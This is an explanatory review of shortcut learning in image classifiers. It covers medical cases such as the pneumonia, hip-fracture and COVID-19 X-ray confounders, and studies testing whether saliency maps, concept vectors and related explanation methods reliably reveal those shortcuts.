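Both SpRAy and Neuhaus and colleagues' method rely on a person recognising a feature when they see it. Some features defeat this. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but doctors generally cannot identify the features that would let them do so reliably. OSCAR, a method that Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replaces the person's eye with a comparison between three models:

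- the model under test
- a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex
- a reference model trained for the original task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated

OSCAR computes attribution maps for all three models on the same test pictures. It divides each map into regions and ranks them by their average attribution. For each model, it then takes the median rank of each region over all the pictures, which gives one list of ranks per model.

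If the tested model's list resembles the attribute model's, that may only be because both models use the middle of the picture, as any sensible model would. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the reference model's list can explain. Let a be the correlation between the tested model and the attribute model, b between the tested model and the reference, and c between the attribute model and the reference. The partial correlation is

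(a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

With b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, a correlation of a = 0.3 gives a partial correlation of 0, so the reference model explains all of the resemblance. If a is 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.72, and most of the resemblance remains.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had deliberately biased. One learned to recognise blonde hair from 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blonde men and 25 women who were not blonde. Others learned to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays or Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the misleading attribute. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to the hair and X-ray training data, the partial correlation fell and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose, as expected if the partial correlation measures reliance on the shortcut.

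The same experiments show why checking whether a model encodes the attribute is not enough. A simple classifier predicted gender almost perfectly from the biased hair model's internal features, scoring 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. The score was still 0.97 for the balanced model, even though that model was much more accurate on the worst group.

OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. For the biased hair models, the lower part of the face stood out. To check that these regions mattered, the researchers used the maps to weaken the network's features in some regions and strengthen them in others. For one network, accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at about 21% on average. On chest X-rays the gains were small or absent, possibly because the cues spread over much of the image, which would limit how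 well a map of regions can target them.

The result is still a correlation. Two models can use the same region for different reasons, and the reference model may have its own shortcuts.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR produces a single map for the whole dataset, so it can average away a shortcut that affects only some pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) calculates the comparison separately for each picture. Each picture gets a shortcut map, which marks the regions that make the tested model resemble the attribute model, and a task map, which marks the regions that make the tested model resemble the reference model. The method then sorts pictures with similar pairs of maps into groups, usually eight.

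These groups can help people decide which pictures to inspect. The researchers found the groups and measured their error rates on half of the test pictures, then used them to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors. In one group of celebrity photographs, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, although its overall accuracy was 87%. Nine of the ten pictures showed men, and eight showed people with blonde hair. An auditor who already had the gender labels might therefore have found many of these errors by checking the blonde men.

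The evidence for the task maps is stronger than for the shortcut maps. Covering an eighth of each Waterbirds picture, with the regions chosen from the groups' task maps, lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Covering shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Hiding a shortcut should ideally also narrow the gap between the best and worst groups, but this did not happen. On chest X-rays, covering the shortcut regions of each picture narrowed the gap by 11.8 points for one network and widened it by 3.2 for another. These tests are not conclusive, because covering part of a picture also makes it unlike the training data.

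The maps are also easy to misread. A region adds to the resemblance if both models rank it higher, or both rank it lower, than the reference model would predict. A bright area on a shortcut map may therefore be unimportant to both models.

### What a person still has to supply

| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Pictures sorted by class | Someone to work out what each cluster shares and whether it is a valid reason for the answer |
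| CAVs and TCAV | A named concept, examples with and without it, and a choice of layer | A judgement on whether the class should depend on the concept |
| CRP | A choice of channels | An interpretation of what each channel responds to |
| Neural PCA components | No marked pixels | An interpretation of what each component shows |
| OSCAR | A suspected attribute, labels for it, nearly balanced training data and roughly aligned pictures | An explanation of why the marked regions matter |
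| Shortcut groups | The same as OSCAR, plus a number of groups | Inspection of the riskiest groups |

Anders and colleagues used SpRAy's clusters to label which pictures contained an artifact, then fitted concept vectors to those labels. This saves people from labelling every picture by hand, but a picture in the wrong cluster gets the wrong label. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or the groups are very unequal in size, so the labels are least reliable where exceptions to the shortcut are rare.

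## What have explanations uncovered in models built for real use?

The source tags and the blue padding were in benchmark pictures, where a wrong answer harms nobody. Researchers have also found shortcuts in models for medical diagnosis, factory inspection and network security. In several of the best-known cases, they discovered the problem without an explanation, usually by testing the model on data from somewhere else, and then used an explanation to help identify the cue.

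Most of the medical studies measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random picture with the disease a higher score than a random picture without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from an Indiana hospital network whose images were not used in training.

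The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new pictures from the two, but only 0.815 on pictures from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on pictures from either training hospital alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The mixture is easier because the hospital is a clue. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray had an AUC of 0.861 on the mixture. AUC is calculated over pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. At these rates, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH in about 73% of pairs, and the rule gets all of those right. In almost all the other pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the rule ranks them equally, which counts as half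 right.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital a picture came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH pictures and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. They made heatmaps for 100 NIH pictures, each divided into 49 regions. On average, 36 of the regions were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially influential because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

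These heatmaps explain the network that identified the hospital, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the same cues. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

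| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital an X-ray came from predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two AUCs was statistically significant in all four unequal sets. External testing and this experiment revealed the problem, and the heatmaps only illustrated how a network could recognise a hospital.

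Performance can also drop between hospitals for reasons other than a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. The two networks that were each trained on a single hospital's X-rays did significantly worse at the other training hospital, but not in Indiana.

Training and using a model in one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network told Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images, all taken with portable scanners. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers learned this only when they looked through the images themselves.

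### Hip fractures and the scanner

A test set built to break the correlation can also reveal a shortcut in data from the same source. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) took this approach with 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Its image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

The researchers were suspicious because the same kind of model could predict a great deal besides fractures. It predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79. Most of these variables were associated with fractures. A model that used only facts about how the hospital handled the case, without the X-ray, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

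To separate the effect of the fracture from that of these clues, Badgeley and colleagues tested the image model on smaller sets with roughly equal numbers of X-rays with and without a fracture. They chose the X-rays without a fracture to match those with one in more and more respects.

| What the researchers matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
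| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient variables and hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

A model that could recognise a broken bone should still rank many of the matched pairs correctly. This model did no better than chance once matching had removed the other clues, so most or all of its apparent skill came from them. Matching was enough to show this, without a heatmap. But it requires records of the suspected variables, so it can't reveal a clue that nobody recorded.

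Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables for that test, but the result suggests that a network can learn to detect hip fractures without relying on these clues.

The shortcut matters even if the model is used only in its original hospital. A doctor who already knows that a patient is old and has just fallen may treat the model's output as independent evidence, although the model has partly inferred the same facts from the image. The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient's data as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the images and patient data together. The small loss comes from counting some of the evidence twice.

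### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, but the figures here are from the preprint.

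The task looked so easy because of how the training data were put together. The negative examples were mostly the 112,120 NIH pictures that Zech and colleagues had used. The positive examples came from a collection of 408 pictures gathered from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them showing COVID-19. A rule that recognised only which collection a picture came from would have had an AUC above 0.999 on these data.

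The network's AUC was 0.992 on new X-rays from the same collections but 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over chance. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative examples came from one region. The AUC of those networks still fell from 0.995 on the Spanish X-rays to 0.70 on the original collections.

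They considered other reasons for the drop, but simpler models did no better. The gap also did not close when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which made the labels more like those of images published in journals.

External testing had therefore shown that something was wrong before the researchers used any explanation. They used the attribution method Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines instead of one. The baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart.

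For a second kind of explanation, DeGrave and colleagues trained two networks to redraw X-rays. One made COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the other did the reverse. They trained other networks alongside these to distinguish redrawn X-rays from real ones, which encouraged realistic results. Redrawing an X-ray in one direction and then back had to reproduce the original, which discouraged needless changes. The redrawn X-rays usually changed the COVID-19 classifiers' predictions, so they work as counterfactual explanations.

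The redrawing networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Because these changes happened together, the redrawn pictures couldn't show how much each one mattered.

The researchers therefore edited single features by hand. In one test, they swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative picture rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The positive picture's score fell, but the network still gave it a probability of almost 99%. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive examples, raised the score sharply but left the answer negative. The researchers edited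 too few pictures to show how often these features decided the answer.

The explanations could reveal shortcuts that external testing would miss because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, in both sets of data. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, which could work in every hospital but be useless in an emergency department, where patients have not had the treatment yet.

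### Coloured patches beside moles

In the skin lesion case, the explanation played a larger part in the discovery. Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to a network trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion pictures. They found that the network used the coloured patches that lie on the skin beside some of the harmless moles. A patch beside a cancerous mole could therefore make the network more likely to classify the mole as harmless.

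Ordinary test accuracy is unlikely to reveal this, since the patches lie beside harmless moles. Anders and colleagues add that an accidental artifact like this influences a model less than an attacker's planted trigger does, because the artifact almost always appears with valid evidence for the class.

The researchers' procedure uses a concept activation vector to confirm that a model is sensitive to an artifact found by clustering. They also tested their corrections on the skin lesion data.

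### Do newer medical models still have this problem?

A year into the pandemic, a review found no clinically usable models for imaging COVID-19. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a major reason for this. It adds that the problem also occurs with other diseases and other types of network, and that more data doesn't necessarily help.

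The data that developers collect seems to matter more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative pictures. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain other shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative examples, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

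Comparisons with doctors can be misleading for the same reason. In *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (2022), networks outperformed radiologists on X-rays from the datasets used to train the networks, especially two of those datasets. The networks also did better on these datasets than on others, so some of their advantage may have come from learning features of the datasets rather than signs of the disease.

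Some recent models remain accurate on external data. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026) tested a model that sorts pictures of the larynx into low and high risk. Its AUC was 0.89 on internal data, 0.85 on pictures from Greece and 0.88 on pictures from Spain, and neither external result differed significantly from the internal one. This is much better than the COVID-19 networks did, but the model could still be using a shortcut that works in all three places.

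Recent evidence also suggests that models can use shortcuts no person can see. Achara and colleagues (2025) cite their own earlier study, in which classifiers for Alzheimer's disease used cues related to sex and race in brain scans. Because their newer experiments used deliberately biased models, the results can't show how common such shortcuts are in clinical products.

### Models trained without labels

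All the models discussed so far learned from labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data, for instance by learning which pictures are similar. Developers then use its internal features as the starting point for many other systems. Unsupervised learning is also used for anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal products look like and flags the ones that differ.

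Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels. They adapted attribution methods to explain features and anomaly scores, and applied these methods to widely used image models. In tests on medical images and industrial inspection, systems built on these models performed significantly worse after plausible changes to the data or its processing. The explanations identified the faulty strategies, and the tests confirmed that they were harmful. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also lists anomaly detection among the tasks in which researchers have found Clever Hans behaviour.

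The hip X-rays show how a spurious feature can be prominent before anyone trains a model for the final task. Badgeley and colleagues passed them through a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and found the direction in which the resulting features varied most. The make of scanner used for each X-ray explained 59% of the variation in that direction. The network had learned nothing about fractures, but a classifier trained on its features could easily use information about the scanner to make predictions.

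A developer who builds on someone else's model can inherit its weaknesses without having the data that caused them. The same weakness can affect many systems, and correcting the final classifier in one does not fix the others. Each developer also has to test their own system, because a feature that is spurious for one task may be relevant to another.

### Encrypted network traffic

Network operators use classifiers to identify which app produced a stream of internet traffic, or whether malicious software did. Encryption hides the content, so the classifiers must rely on other features, such as the timing and headers of the data packets. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) reports that earlier studies found some accurate models recognised mobile apps by the packets' timestamps. Such models can fail when a device randomises its timestamps or turns them off.

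Wang and colleagues look for these shortcuts in the data, without explaining any model. Their tool, BiasSeeker, extracts every field from the packets and measures how much each one reveals about the class. The measure is adjusted mutual information:

(I − E) / (max(H(field), H(class)) − E)

I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the class. E is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled, and H measures how uncertain each quantity is by itself. Adjusting for E prevents a meaningless field from looking informative by chance. A serial number unique to each packet identifies the class of every packet in the dataset, but it does so equally well after the labels are shuffled, so I equals E and the score is 0.

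A person then examines the fields with the highest scores and sorts the suspicious ones into three categories, each with its own check:

- **Identifiers that leak the label** through the way someone collected or labelled the data.
- **Absolute values** that are specific to one device or session. The researchers convert these to relative values, such as the time since an earlier packet, and see how far the score falls. A large fall suggests that the field was informative mainly because it identified the device or session.
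- **Low-level settings** that reflect the network environment. For these, the researchers compare how the field's values are distributed for the same class in two datasets. If they differ a lot, a rule based on the field is unlikely to transfer.

The study covers 19 public datasets. This approach suits network traffic because every packet field, unlike a pixel, has a defined meaning. It also works before anyone has trained a model.

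A high score shows only that a shortcut is available. To test whether a classifier uses it, Wang and colleagues blank out, randomise or transform the field and measure the change in performance, much as other researchers removed the tag from the horse pictures. The ranking can also miss shortcuts, because a field with a low score can still carry some information, and two fields that reveal nothing separately may identify an app when a model combines them. Both possibilities count against Wang and colleagues' argument that any field a model exploits must carry some information about the class and should therefore rank near the top.

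## Can explanations find a shortcut that nobody suspects?

When DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps for their COVID-19 networks, tests on X-rays from other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong. A developer who has an accurate model and no outside data gets no such warning. For that developer, an explanation can reveal a shortcut only if it depends on what the model computes and contains a sign of the shortcut that a person will notice.

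### Do heatmaps depend on the model?

An edge detector is a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a trained model, so its output can't explain one. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps for an image classifier. Someone who trusts a heatmap because it traces the object could trust the edge detector's output for the same reason.

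They proposed two tests that any attribution method should pass:

- **Random weights.** Replace the trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the heatmap each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the training labels and train a second network until it has memorised over 95% of them. It does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

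The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces much cleaner pictures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified react to random weights.

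Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map was near zero. The shape survives because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels zero attribution. Even an untrained network therefore produces a digit-shaped map for a white digit on a black background.

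Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a faithful method would then give similar maps for both. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and distinctive. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so it passed the check. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they argue that this requirement may be too weak to help choose between methods.

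Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise passes the weight test. The test often compares maps by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. One factor in the index depends on the covariance between the two maps. Two maps of independent noise have no covariance, so they count as very different and pass the test, although neither explains anything. This gives noisy gradient maps an advantage in the test.

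Binder and colleagues show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing in the layers above can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the input gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation therefore does well on the blurring test but poorly on the randomisation test.

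The weight test can identify a method that ignores the model, but passing it means little by itself, because noise would also give low similarity. Researchers sometimes read more into a pass. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image model and takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses.

### Changing the map without changing the answer

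A faithful map should also stay roughly the same when the picture and the model's answer do. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that it need not. They chose a target map and searched for a slightly altered picture x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ × ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where h is the heatmap, f is the network's output, x is the original picture and γ sets the balance between the two aims. They did this for 100 pictures with each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. The network's classifications never changed, its outputs typically moved by about a thousandth, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. One picture of a dog ended up with the heatmap of a cat.

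The cause is the shape of the network's output. The gradient at a picture is perpendicular to the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. Many networks use the activation function max(0, x), which makes that surface a set of flat pieces that meet at sharp angles, so a tiny change to the picture can greatly change the gradient's direction while the score stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps by replacing max(0, x) with a smooth function, (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx)) with β around 1, when computing the explanation.

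Altering the model instead of the picture can also change the heatmap. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that, under a common assumption about data, any classifier can be replaced by one that gives the same answers on all the data but produces almost any chosen heatmap.

These results matter even to a developer who is checking their own model for accidental shortcuts and has no reason to expect tampering, because a model's answers on the data don't determine its explanations. A milder version of this problem occurs without an attacker. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations can change with the measure of distance between data points, even when the classifiers perform similarly.

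### Planting a shortcut to see who finds it

To measure how often a method misses unknown shortcuts, researchers must know where the shortcuts are. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore built models with known shortcuts. Their networks estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a spurious feature to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

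The researchers confirmed each model's reliance on the feature with a "spurious score". They took pictures that lacked the feature and that the model placed in other classes, then added the feature. The score was the fraction of these pictures that the model now placed in the class associated with the feature. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features in every class.

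They then used SSIM to compare heatmaps in three ways:

- **Known signal.** How closely does the spurious model's map, for a picture with the feature, match an ideal map that marks only the feature? A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** For a picture without the feature, how similar are the maps of the spurious and normal models? A high value means that an inspector who sees only such pictures would find nothing unusual.
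- **False alarm.** For a picture with the feature, how similar are the maps of the two models? A high value means that the method may suggest a shortcut in a model that doesn't use one.

They also compared the normal model's map directly with the ideal map of the feature. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and over 0.75 as high. These are the results for bone age, where SmoothGrad is the input gradient averaged over noisy copies of the picture.

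| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Normal model's map against the ideal tag map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the tag when the picture contained it, and all four missed the blur. The last column is worrying because the input gradient's map also matched the tag in a model that did not rely on it, at 0.56 compared with 0.65 in the model that did. For dog breeds, the match was higher in the normal model (0.76) than in the spurious one (0.71). A developer who saw either model's map would have suspected the tag, and would have been wrong about the normal model.

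Guided Backpropagation was the best method for finding a known tag, but it was also the one that most often highlighted the tag in bone-age models that did not use it. This fits its failure in the weight test. A method that mostly traces edges will highlight a tag's sharp edges in any model.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heatmaps don't help people detect the shortcut unless they have pictures with the feature. But by the paper's own rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ for three of the methods. Still, an inspector with one model has no normal model to compare it with, and a difference between two maps of a hand might not suggest that the model relies on a tag missing from the picture.

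The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, which uses concept activation vectors, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. It seemed less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores of spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so testing only the concepts that should matter won't reveal a model's reliance on the tag.

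The other method, influence functions, ranks training pictures by how much each one affects the model's loss on a given test picture. When the test picture had a tag, tagged training pictures ranked higher for the spurious model than for the sound one. Those pictures all belonged to the same class, so the spurious model also scored better on a standard quality measure, the share of top-ranked pictures from the correct class.

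### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Similarity scores only approximate what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features, but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

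| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Concept scores may have helped because each one has a name. A participant who has just heard about tags can look for the tag in a list, but would have to interpret a heatmap.

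Even without a warning, the explanations had some effect. Participants who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, and the paper marks these ratings as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people were less confident in the model but not ready to reject it. The influential training pictures lowered the normal model's rating just as much, which suggests that participants were becoming more doubtful in general more than they were detecting the shortcut.

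These results look very different from those of the wolf and husky experiment, in which nearly all the students named the background after seeing LIME explanations. That test was easier, and asking the students how the classifier told the animals apart already hinted that they should look for a cue.

Other user studies that Adebayo and colleagues review are also discouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers on new pictures. In a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

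### Was the test too hard?

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the inspector sees only pictures without the spurious feature. This is often untrue for developers who train their own models, because the data from which the model learned the shortcut must contain the feature. Clustering methods such as SpRAy search such data, so the 2022 results provide little evidence about clustered heatmaps.

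Adebayo and colleagues examined one automatic search, called ACE, which cuts pictures into segments, groups similar segments, and tests each group as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. Clustering heatmaps avoids segmentation, but it can't separate pictures by a feature that the heatmaps don't show.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the measures themselves in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They made ideal heatmaps and heatmaps of pure noise, and scored both on the known-signal measure. The ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so a heatmap with a high score may still be noise.

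Their alternative replaces the human inspector with a classifier:

1. Train 100 networks on data with a planted feature and 100 on data without it.
2. Compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations of new pictures from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing. The tests covered a heatmap method (Integrated Gradients), a method that lists influential training examples, and one that extracts concepts from the network. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes.

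| Collection and planted feature | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Influential examples did best on dSprites, and heatmaps did best on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues call concept extraction consistently the worst, but it was the worst in five of the six rows of results. The exception was dSprites with noise, where it beat the heatmaps.

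Surprisingly, the classifier identified the kind of network from its heatmap at least 98% of the time even for 3dshapes pictures that lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unaffected class. People could see no obvious sign of the difference in these maps. Learning a shortcut for one class had apparently changed how the networks processed the others.

Explanations can therefore contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even when a person can't see it. But the researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks whose faults they had planted and labelled, and tested it on networks with the same planted feature, so its training data already included the shortcut. A developer with a single network and no idea what might be wrong with it couldn't build such a classifier. One trained on many kinds of planted fault could help if it also recognised new kinds, but this experiment did not test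 that.

### Which methods find a visible cue?

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared a wider range of methods on a more realistic task, detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three artifacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training examples. The artifact was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanting cover over the lower part of the picture. The same share of positive test pictures had the artifact, so the networks' AUC rose as they relied more on it, and came close to 1 when every positive example had it.

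The study has two measures, both restricted to pictures in which the artifact changed the model's answer:

- **Confounder sensitivity** is the share of the artifact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions. It should be 0 for a model trained without artifacts and rise as the model relies on them more.
- **Explanation similarity** is the correlation between the maps for the same picture with and without the artifact. It should be low if the model relies on the artifact, because the answer has changed and the explanation should too.

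SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP estimates how much each part of the picture contributes to the prediction by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other parts. It was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the lines, possibly because it works with patches of the picture and a patch can cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net is a classifier with a built-in explanation: it draws a map for each disease, then makes its prediction from the maps with a simple linear model. It had the most balanced results.

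The gradient-based methods did poorly, especially Guided Backpropagation, whose sensitivity was about the same whether or not the model relied on the artifact. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' results, even though Guided Backpropagation came first on one of their measures. It highlights a visible tag whether or not the model uses it, so it does well when the test includes only models that use the tag.

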